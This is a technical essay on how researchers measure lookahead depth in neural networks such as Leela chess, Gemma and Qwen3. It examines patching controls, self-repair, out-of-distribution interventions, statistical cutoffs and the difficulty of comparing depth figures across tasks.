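The same log-odds reduction can change Leela's move in one position and not in another. The table converts three reductions into probabilities. In layer 10, the average reduction is 0.55 for the control squares that Jenner and colleagues used and 1.88 for the third move's square. The other value, 1.5, is the cutoff they used for attention weights.

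| Probability before | After a reduction of 0.55 | After 1.5 | After 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 80% | 70% | 47% | 38% |
| 95% | 92% | 81% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

A move with a probability above 50% always ranks first, so reducing its log odds by 1.5 can't change what Leela plays if the move starts at 95%. Changing Leela's choice would take a reduction of at least 2.94.

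If the correct move starts at 50%, whether it remains the top move after the patch depends on the runner-up. Suppose the patch lowers only the correct move's score, and its probability falls to 18%. A runner-up that starts at 10% rises to 16% and stays behind, but one that starts at 40% rises to 65% and becomes the top move.

In the solved puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the median probability of the correct move was 79.5%. Reducing the log odds of such a move by 1.88 would lower its probability to 37%, which may or may not keep it ranked first. The average effect therefore doesn't show how often disrupting the third move changes Leela's choice. Measuring that requires counting the puzzles in which the top-ranked move changes.

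However, a count like this is a poor guide to which parts of a network contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it ignores contributions that fall just short of changing the answer, and can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to cross the threshold. They recommend a continuous measure for exploring a network, but accept a count for confirming a finished hypothesis.

Log odds also conceal the reason for a change. If $s_c$ is the network's raw score for the correct move and $s_j$ its score for each other legal move, then

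$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{s_j}.$$

The log odds can fall because the correct move's score drops, because another move's score rises, or because the patch has damaged the network so badly that it barely distinguishes between moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, a network that guessed at random would give each move a probability of 3.3%. If the correct move started at 50%, its log odds would fall by 3.4, much more than the effect of patching the third move's square. Even a large reduction is therefore hard to interpret without a control.

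The measure can even affect where in a text the information seems to be. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched GPT-2 XL while it completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effects at the last token of the landmark's name added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability. The ratio was only 1.22 when they used logit difference, the gap between the raw scores of the right answer and a wrong one. An experimenter who counts the distance to a later word from the position with the largest effect can therefore get a different distance by changing the measure.

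### Effects that come out too small

Intervening on one component can miss information spread across several. When Ma and Rui patched the attention heads of Gemma-3-27B one at a time at the newline, no single head had a measurable effect on the rhyme. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends to the last word of the first line. Patching the top one, two or three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of cases.

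Cutting a single weight in L12H12 has the same limitation, and Cruz acknowledges that patching, too, may miss effects distributed across several components.

Networks can also partly recover from the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of individual attention heads and measured how much the rest of the model compensated. It found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but the repair was noisy and incomplete, and the amount varied between heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier result in which later components made up for about 70% of what the experimenters had removed.

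Repair on that scale could hide a future step. If information about the step adds 2.0 to the log odds and the network recovers 70% of that effect, the experimenter measures 0.6. This is barely above the chess control's 0.55, although repair would reduce the control's effect too.

Backup components seem to switch on when they detect damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along and oppose the signal that the experimenter removes. They tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons by a dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its original value, at $-1$ it has its value for a matching statement with the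 opposite truth value, and at 0 it is halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict then follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Suppose a component has $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. With the neuron intact, it contributes −2, so it works against the right verdict. At the halfway point it contributes 1, and after a full swap it contributes 4. Its response to the neuron is the same throughout, even though the change in its contribution makes it look like a backup that has switched on.

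Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task. Opposition may be less common than these results suggest, because the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

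If the account extends to lookahead, some disagreements about causal depth could come from differences in dose. Swapping in activations from a matching input gives a dose of −1, while setting them to zero gives whatever dose zero represents for that input. Two teams could measure different effects at the same offset for this reason alone. Patching h4 by a quarter, a half and then completely would show how the effect grows with the dose.

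With self-repair, the measured effect still fairly reflects how the network would behave without the information, but it understates how much the information contributes while the network is intact.

### Effects that come out too large

Some squares and words, such as a square next to the enemy king or the last word of a couplet's first line, matter whether or not the network looks ahead. A random location is therefore too weak a control for them.

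Interventions can also put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing a key word with a similar one, and adding random noise to the key word's representation. For facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason noise and word swaps give different results in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and normally give 58% of their attention to "Mary". When noise was added to the second "John", these heads gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring a set of earlier heads fully recovered the model's performance after a word swap, but recovered only about half of it after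 noise. Zhang and Nanda treat this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information.

Jenner and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by using legal boards with one small change. But after the patch, h4 reflects a board with an altered h6 while the other squares reflect the original board, and no real position produces that combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context. Zeroing an attention weight has a similar effect, because a square's attention weights over the board normally add up to 1, and removing a large one leaves a total that did not occur in training.

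Steering often goes further outside the normal range. Maar and colleagues multiplied their steering vectors by 1.5 because values slightly above 1 worked more consistently. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, adding the vector once moves an average activation from 1 to −1, so adding 1.5 times the vector moves it to −2. Naturally occurring values lie between 1 and −1, and the straight-line rule is supported only in that range.

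*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied some features by up to 15. The paper finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes misleadingly.

A software library for studying reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), includes an automatic check for this. It estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's normal activations, then measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them:

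$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the check flags anything with $D$ above 2, and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. The cutoff of 2 would need adjusting for Leela. If activations with $n$ dimensions follow a normal distribution, a typical $D$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. For the 768 activations on one square, that is about 28, so a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly everything. The check would also miss the mismatch between h4 and h6 if it were applied to one square at a time, because each square can look normal on its own.

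Patching several layers at once also tends to enlarge the effect. When Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint effect is real, but it shouldn't be compared with a result from one layer.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results adds a further bias. Suppose a network has 30 layers, and a probe on the newline is really no better than one on the next token at any of them. If chance independently shifts the measured gap between the two probes by about 4 percentage points at each layer, the largest of the 30 gaps will average about 8 points.

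For each model, Ma and Rui report the gap at the layer where it is largest. This biases the gap upward, and their confidence intervals don't account for it. The bias can't plausibly explain the 38-point gap they found for Gemma-3-27B, but it could explain much of the 11-point gap for the smallest Gemma-3 model. Choosing the layer on half of the couplets and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the bias.

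Defining causal depth as the largest offset that passes a test can also change the figure. If an experimenter tests ten offsets at which the intervention has no effect, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The experimenter would then report the furthest passing offset as the causal depth.

### What would show that a network uses a future step

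Convincing evidence that a network uses the step at offset $k$ as a future step would meet three requirements:

- **A matched control location.** The control should matter about as much for the present position as the target does, without being part of the expected continuation. In chess, it could be a square equally close to the enemy king.
- **An edit that changes only that step.** The intervention should alter what the network represents about the future step and leave its information about the present alone.
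- **A predicted change in the present output.** The experimenter should say beforehand which move or word will become more likely.

The last requirement is the best protection against mistaking damage for lookahead, because damage can easily make a good move less likely but will rarely make one particular sacrifice the top move. On the corrupted boards, Leela gives the original winning move a probability below 10%. If restoring the clean activations on h4 made it the top move again, damage would be an unlikely explanation.

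The main cases meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Case | Matched control | Only the future step changes | Predicted change in present output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, third move | Partly. The control is strict but not matched for present importance | No. The patch replaces everything on the square | Partly. The right move falls, but the test doesn't predict which move rises |
| Leela, seventh move | Partly, and the margin is small | No | Only a small fall in the right move |
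| Gemma-3-27B, rhyme at the newline | Mostly. Zeros and an unrelated sentence have almost no effect | Partly. The patch also carries the sound of the last word | No. The predicted change comes at the end of the line |
| Qwen3, "an" before "accountant" | Mostly. The control is an equal number of random features | Mostly. The features represent the noun and act largely through others | Yes. "An" becomes more likely |

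The article experiment by Hanna and Ameisen comes closest to meeting all three, but it shows an offset of only 1. The evidence for the third move in chess is strong in a different way, because patching, ablation and probing all point to the same square. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends such agreement between methods, along with tests on new examples.

Meeting all three requirements would still not show that the network has only one way of using the step. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about how the edit changes the output on the inputs tested, but doesn't establish that the edited part is the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to other inputs.

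The requirement about the present output also affects the figure for the carrot couplet. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, Haiku still began the line with "His hunger was". The first word to change was "like", which became "a", three words before "rabbit" would have appeared. The printed example therefore supports a causal depth of 3, not the 6 given by counting from the newline, unless the intervention also shifted the probabilities of the first three words without changing the words themselves.

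## Cutoffs, units and task limits: why the published figures do not compare

Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme about seven tokens early, Leela shows a faint effect from a move six turns ahead, and Qwen3 prepares for a noun one token ahead. A ranking of the three networks by these numbers would mostly reflect differences between the experiments, which used tasks of different lengths, different controls and different kinds of step.

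The table lists the main cases. "None stated" means that the researchers gave no fixed rule for when an effect counts.

| Case | Figure as stated | Offset and unit | Evidence | Baseline or control | Cutoff | Ceiling | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | "2 turns ahead" | 2 turns | Patching, ablation, probe | Largest of 61 other squares; random network | None stated | 2 | 22,500 hard puzzles that Leela solves |
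| Cruz, chess | "up to seven moves ahead" | 6 turns | Patching, ablation, probe | Other squares; random network | "Non-negligible" | 6 | About 2,200 seven-move puzzles, in sets of at least 50 |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Present in 85.9% of puzzles | 2 turns | Patching, puzzle by puzzle | Same patch on a random square | 95th percentile of the control | 2 | 5,597 puzzles that Leela "forgets" |
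| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | "Long-term effects" of actions | None | Probe | Same probe on the raw board | None stated | End of the level | All steps of 1,000 test episodes |
| Pal and colleagues, text | N = 3 | 3 tokens | Probe, trained prompt | Word pairs, at offset 1 only | None stated | 3 | Positions where GPT-J's next token was right |
| Ma and Rui, text | Nothing at k = 8 | 7 tokens | Probe | Token frequencies | Overlapping 95% intervals | 7 | 200 random passages |
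| Ma and Rui, couplets | About 8 tokens past the newline | About 7 tokens | Patching | Zeros; an unrelated sentence | "Substantially redirects" the rhyme | About 7 | Five pairs of first lines |
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | "An" before its noun | 1 token | Ablating and boosting features | Random features | None stated | 1 | 458 descriptions |
| Nainani and colleagues, code | Token 305, while producing token 297 | 8 tokens | Feature readout, steering | None | Every condition must hold | End of the program | First 60 problems the model solved |
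| Pochinkov and colleagues, paragraphs | "5+ tokens" | None | Reconstructed text | Blank prompt | Closest match to text with real tokens supplied | End of the paragraph | Paragraph breaks |

### One set of results, three depths

Suppose an experimenter patches the squares of a chess network's future moves and measures how much the log odds of its first move fall. The numbers below are invented. Patching a random square reduces the log odds by 0.05, and patching the most influential unrelated square reduces them by 0.55.

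| Future move | Offset | Log-odds reduction | Above a random square? | Above the largest other square? | At least 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2 | 1.9 | Yes, by 1.85 | Yes, by 1.35 | Yes |
| Fifth | 4 | 0.7 | Yes, by 0.65 | Yes, by 0.15 | No |
| Seventh | 6 | 0.15 | Yes, by 0.10 | No | No |
| **Causal depth** | | | **6** | **4** | **2** |

Each difference has a standard error of 0.03, so even the smallest one that passes is more than three standard errors from zero. The experimenter can therefore truthfully report that the network looks ahead to the seventh, fifth or third move, depending on the rule. The random-square rule detects any effect, the largest-other-square rule detects effects that stand out from those on other squares, and the fixed threshold detects effects that are large in absolute terms.

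The same rule can be stricter in one domain than in another, so using it in both doesn't make the results comparable. A rule that requires an effect to exceed the effect at every other position is stricter on a chessboard than in a line of verse, because the largest of many control effects tends to be higher than the largest of a few. If the control effects are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 61 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of seven only about 1.4.

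The meaning of a margin in percentage points also depends on the metric. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues use macro F1 instead of accuracy, because for most squares the right answer is that the player will never step there again. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each possible answer, then averages the results over the five answers. If "never" is right for 80% of squares, a probe that always predicts it has an accuracy of 80% but a macro F1 of only about 18%.

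### More puzzles, more depth

Researchers often count an effect if it is statistically significant, for example if it exceeds the control by two standard errors. The standard error shrinks as they add puzzles. If the effect has standard deviation $s$ across puzzles and the experiment uses $n$ of them, the smallest difference that passes is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The original Leela result gives a realistic value for $s$. Jenner and colleagues report the third move's effect as 1.88 ± 0.04, where 0.04 is two standard errors, averaged over about 22,500 puzzles, so the standard deviation is about 3. The table below applies this value to the invented effects and adds a ninth move whose effect is only 0.02 above a random square's.

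| Puzzles | Smallest difference that passes | Causal depth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 8 |

The network is the same in every row. A future move's square will rarely have exactly the same average effect as a random control square, and with enough puzzles, any true difference becomes statistically significant. The depth reported under this rule therefore depends partly on how much data the experimenter collected.

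A stricter control limits the problem. The seventh move falls short of the largest other square by 0.40, and more puzzles would only confirm that. The experimenter could instead fix a minimum difference in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie above it. With a minimum of 0.5 above a random square, the fifth move passes with more than about 1,600 puzzles, and the seventh never passes. The depth then settles at 4 as puzzles are added, instead of growing. The 0.5 minimum is still arbitrary, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

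Ma and Rui treat a token in ordinary text as undecodable when the probe's 95% interval overlaps the baseline's. They calculate the interval as if their 21,000 test tokens were independent, but the tokens come from only 200 passages, and those in the same passage share a subject and vocabulary, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They are more careful with the couplets, where they resample whole pairs of first lines and get an interval of 48% to 78% for the newline effect in Gemma-3-27B. Treating the 100 completions as independent would have given about 54% to 72%.

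An average also doesn't show how many puzzles are affected. The invented reduction of 0.15 for the seventh move could mean that every puzzle loses 0.15, which would hardly ever change the move. It could also mean that one puzzle in twenty loses 3.0, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 5%, and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, the network occasionally depends heavily on the seventh move. Cruz's patching plots shade the range of effects across puzzles, which helps distinguish these cases, but the shading doesn't show how precisely the average is known.

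Classifying each item separately avoids the averaging but creates other cutoffs. In the coding experiments, Nainani and colleagues tested each group of features at a range of steering strengths. A group remained a candidate for planning if at least one strength met the conditions without turning the output into nonsense, so each additional strength gave it another chance to pass. They then searched backwards for the earliest position where the intervention still worked, which favours long distances.

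### What the task allows

A three-move puzzle cannot give an offset above 2, and a rhyme eight tokens after the newline cannot give one above 7. A result at its task's limit is therefore only a lower bound. For example, Leela's figure rose from 2 to 6 when Cruz tested the same network on longer puzzles.

The effect is already faint at offset 6, but there is also less data there. If the standard deviation is again about 3, then with 50 puzzles, only differences above 0.85 are detectable. The longest lookahead that can be measured in practice can therefore be shorter than the puzzle, and finding no effect at the seventh move of a rare pattern is weak evidence that the network ignores that move.

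Some experiments have only one possible positive result. The couplet test checks only for the rhyme, so it returns an offset of about 7 or nothing, and the article test returns 1 or nothing. If a model planned the last three words of every line but not the whole line, the couplet test would miss it. The results for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3 therefore show that each model passed a test at the one distance it covered, not that Gemma looks seven times as far ahead.

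The choice of puzzles also affects the profile below the ceiling. Sandmann and colleagues found that 57% of the forgotten puzzles in a general set of 10,000 involve a sacrifice. In the set filtered for difficulty, the share was 87%. Lookahead effects tend to be stronger in puzzles with a sacrifice.

A profile can mislead for the same reason if its points come from different puzzles. An experimenter who measures the third move on all puzzles and the seventh only on long ones would be comparing two kinds of position. Measuring every offset on the same seven-move puzzles avoids this, but the sample is smaller and less typical.

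### Where counting starts and what a step contains

Even within one experiment, it may be unclear where to start counting. The sorting program that Nainani and colleagues studied gives an offset of 8, counted from the token the model is producing. But the earliest relevant feature is active three tokens before that, and counting from there would give 11. In the program for tetrahedral numbers, the feature is active on token 18 while the model is producing token 180. Counting from the feature would give a distance of more than 160 tokens, even though the feature probably carries no information about the formula.

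Steps also differ in how much choice they involve and how much they affect what follows. In the running chess example, Black has only one reply to the knight move, so one of the two steps to checkmate involves no choice. A Sokoban player may walk down a corridor for several steps without deciding anything, then make one push that leaves the level unsolvable. In text, the word "the" in "in the night" follows almost automatically, whereas "night" may determine the rhyme.

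In Sokoban, the network doesn't seem to plan its moves in the order it makes them. Bush and colleagues found that it extends its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several parts at once. It may therefore represent the final push before it has found the pushes that lead there, so the largest decodable offset could cover the whole solution even if the middle of the plan was missing.

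Anyone reporting a single depth for the Sokoban network would also have to say when in the level they measured it. The network makes three rounds of computation for each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so by the fifth move it has had fifteen rounds to work on the level, compared with three at the first. Leela's policy network keeps no state between moves.

### Three possible conversions

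Dividing each offset by the length of the task would put these figures on a common scale, but the results would mostly reflect where the experimenters placed the target. Leela's third move in a three-move puzzle, the seventh move in a seven-move puzzle and a rhyme at the end of a line would all score 100%, because the target is at the end in each case. The conversion also requires a natural end point, which ordinary text often lacks, and many chess games continue after the puzzle stops.

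Bits seem more promising, because they give less weight to obvious steps. If a predictor assigns probability $p$ to the step that occurs, the step carries

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. A certain step carries none and a coin toss carries one. The trouble is that the answer depends on the predictor. In the original chess dataset, the weak network gives each of the player's moves at most 10%, so each carries at least 3.3 bits. Leela gives the same moves at least 50%, so each carries at most one. A three-move puzzle contains two moves by the player, which are worth at least 6.6 bits by one measure and at most 2 by the other.

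Bits also don't measure importance. An even choice between "big" and "large" carries one bit, the same as an even choice between a winning sacrifice and a losing retreat. The last step of a combination may carry almost none. In the running puzzle, the mate is easy to find once the knight and pawn have moved, but the hard part is seeing it from the starting position.

Counting only real decisions would match what people usually mean by planning, but the count depends on how a real decision is defined. If it means a choice between several good moves, these chess puzzles contain none, because the player has only one winning move at each turn. If it means a choice between legal moves, nearly every turn counts. In Sokoban, the choice of which box goes to which target may affect a dozen later steps without being part of any one step.

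These conversions can be useful within one domain, but no conversion makes "seven tokens" comparable with "seven moves". In chess, for example, counting only the player's own turns leaves out the opponent's replies, for which patching has found no clear effect. A researcher who tests several networks on the same items, with the same control and cutoff, doesn't need a conversion. The couplet results for 14 models are comparable for this reason.

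### Depth inferred from choices

Psychologists instead measure how far ahead people look by building models that choose moves by searching, then finding which model best predicts the moves people make. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) did this with a game in which two players try to place four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. Its model scores future positions and passes the scores back up a tree of possible moves. The estimated depth was between 4 and 6 plies and increased with expertise.

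Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models playing the same game. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they move, so the researchers could read the search from the text. They had 27 models play 1,404 games and collected 9,696 complete reasoning traces from 14 of the models. The others, including the proprietary models, provide only summaries. GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

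The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. A depth of 1 means a candidate for the current move, so these figures correspond to offsets of 0 to about 2.5, and the human figures to offsets of 3 to 5. Chen and colleagues caution against relying heavily on this comparison, because the human trees are inferred from moves and the models' trees come from text. A written tree is closer to decodability depth, since it records what a model considered, whether or not those considerations affected the move.

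To find out whether deeper search affected the move, they compared several ways of scoring the candidates. One of them mixes the value of a position with the values of the positions below it. On the model's own turn, the formula is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $h(s)$ scores the position $s$ from patterns on the board and $s'$ ranges over the next positions in the tree. On the opponent's turn, the minimum replaces the maximum. If $\gamma$ is 1, only the ends of the tree count, and if it is 0, only the position right after the candidate move counts. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every language model analysed. Where the two extremes predicted different moves, the shallow version alone was right on 1,236 turns and the full tree alone on 512.

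They also deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and asked for a new move. The table shows how often the move changed.

| Reasoning deleted | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but with the shallow paragraphs about the chosen move restored | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, with the deeper paragraphs restored too | 2.1–3.7% |

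This is good evidence that the written analysis of the chosen move matters and that the deeper paragraphs add little once the shallow ones are present. But a shallow paragraph may contain a verdict, such as that a move looks winning, which the model reached through deeper analysis elsewhere. Restoring the paragraph would then also restore the result of that deeper analysis.

The fitted depth also depends on the scoring formula. Chen and colleagues' formula counts rows of three pieces that a player could still extend to four. An opponent who has such a row after the model's move may be able to win next turn, so the score of even one position reflects something about the next. The more such patterns a formula includes, the less search it needs to explain the same moves. This resembles the question of whether Leela looks ahead or recognises tactical patterns.

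The study shows that a model can represent future moves, even in plain words, when those moves have little influence on its choice. It doesn't measure lookahead in the activations, which could be deeper or shallower than the lookahead in the text. A fairer comparison with people would ignore the written reasoning and fit the model of human play to the language models' moves alone.

### A format for reporting lookahead

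Results are much easier to compare if researchers publish the depth profile and the choices they made in reducing it to a number. The example below uses the invented chess data and adds invented details about the puzzles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output measured | Log odds of the network's first move |
| Selection rule | 10,000 seven-move puzzles that the network solves, with every move landing on a different square |
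| Profile, player's moves | 1.9, 0.7 and 0.15 at offsets 2, 4 and 6 |
| Profile, opponent's moves | 0.05 at offsets 1, 3 and 5 |
| Controls | 0.05 for a random square; 0.55 for the largest other square |
| Standard error of each difference | 0.03, calculated across puzzles |
| Cutoff, fixed in advance | 95% interval entirely above the largest other square |
| Share of puzzles passing | 71%, 34% and 9% at offsets 2, 4 and 6, where 5% would pass by chance |
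| Ceiling | Offset 6 |
| Causal depth | 4 |

The share comes from the same puzzle-by-puzzle test that Sandmann and colleagues used. By that test, the fifth move matters in a minority of puzzles, although its average effect passes the cutoff, and the seventh matters in slightly more puzzles than chance would produce. A reader who prefers a different cutoff can apply it to the profile and get 2 or 6. The ceiling means that the experiment couldn't have found an effect at the ninth move.

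A one-sentence summary could read: "In seven-move puzzles that the network solves, its causal depth is 4 out of a possible 6, measured against the most influential unrelated square."

Most of the entries for the third move in Leela are already available. Jenner and colleagues show how the effects of their attention ablations vary across puzzles, but they give only averages for square patching. The main missing entry is the share of puzzles in which patching the third move's square has a larger effect than the control.
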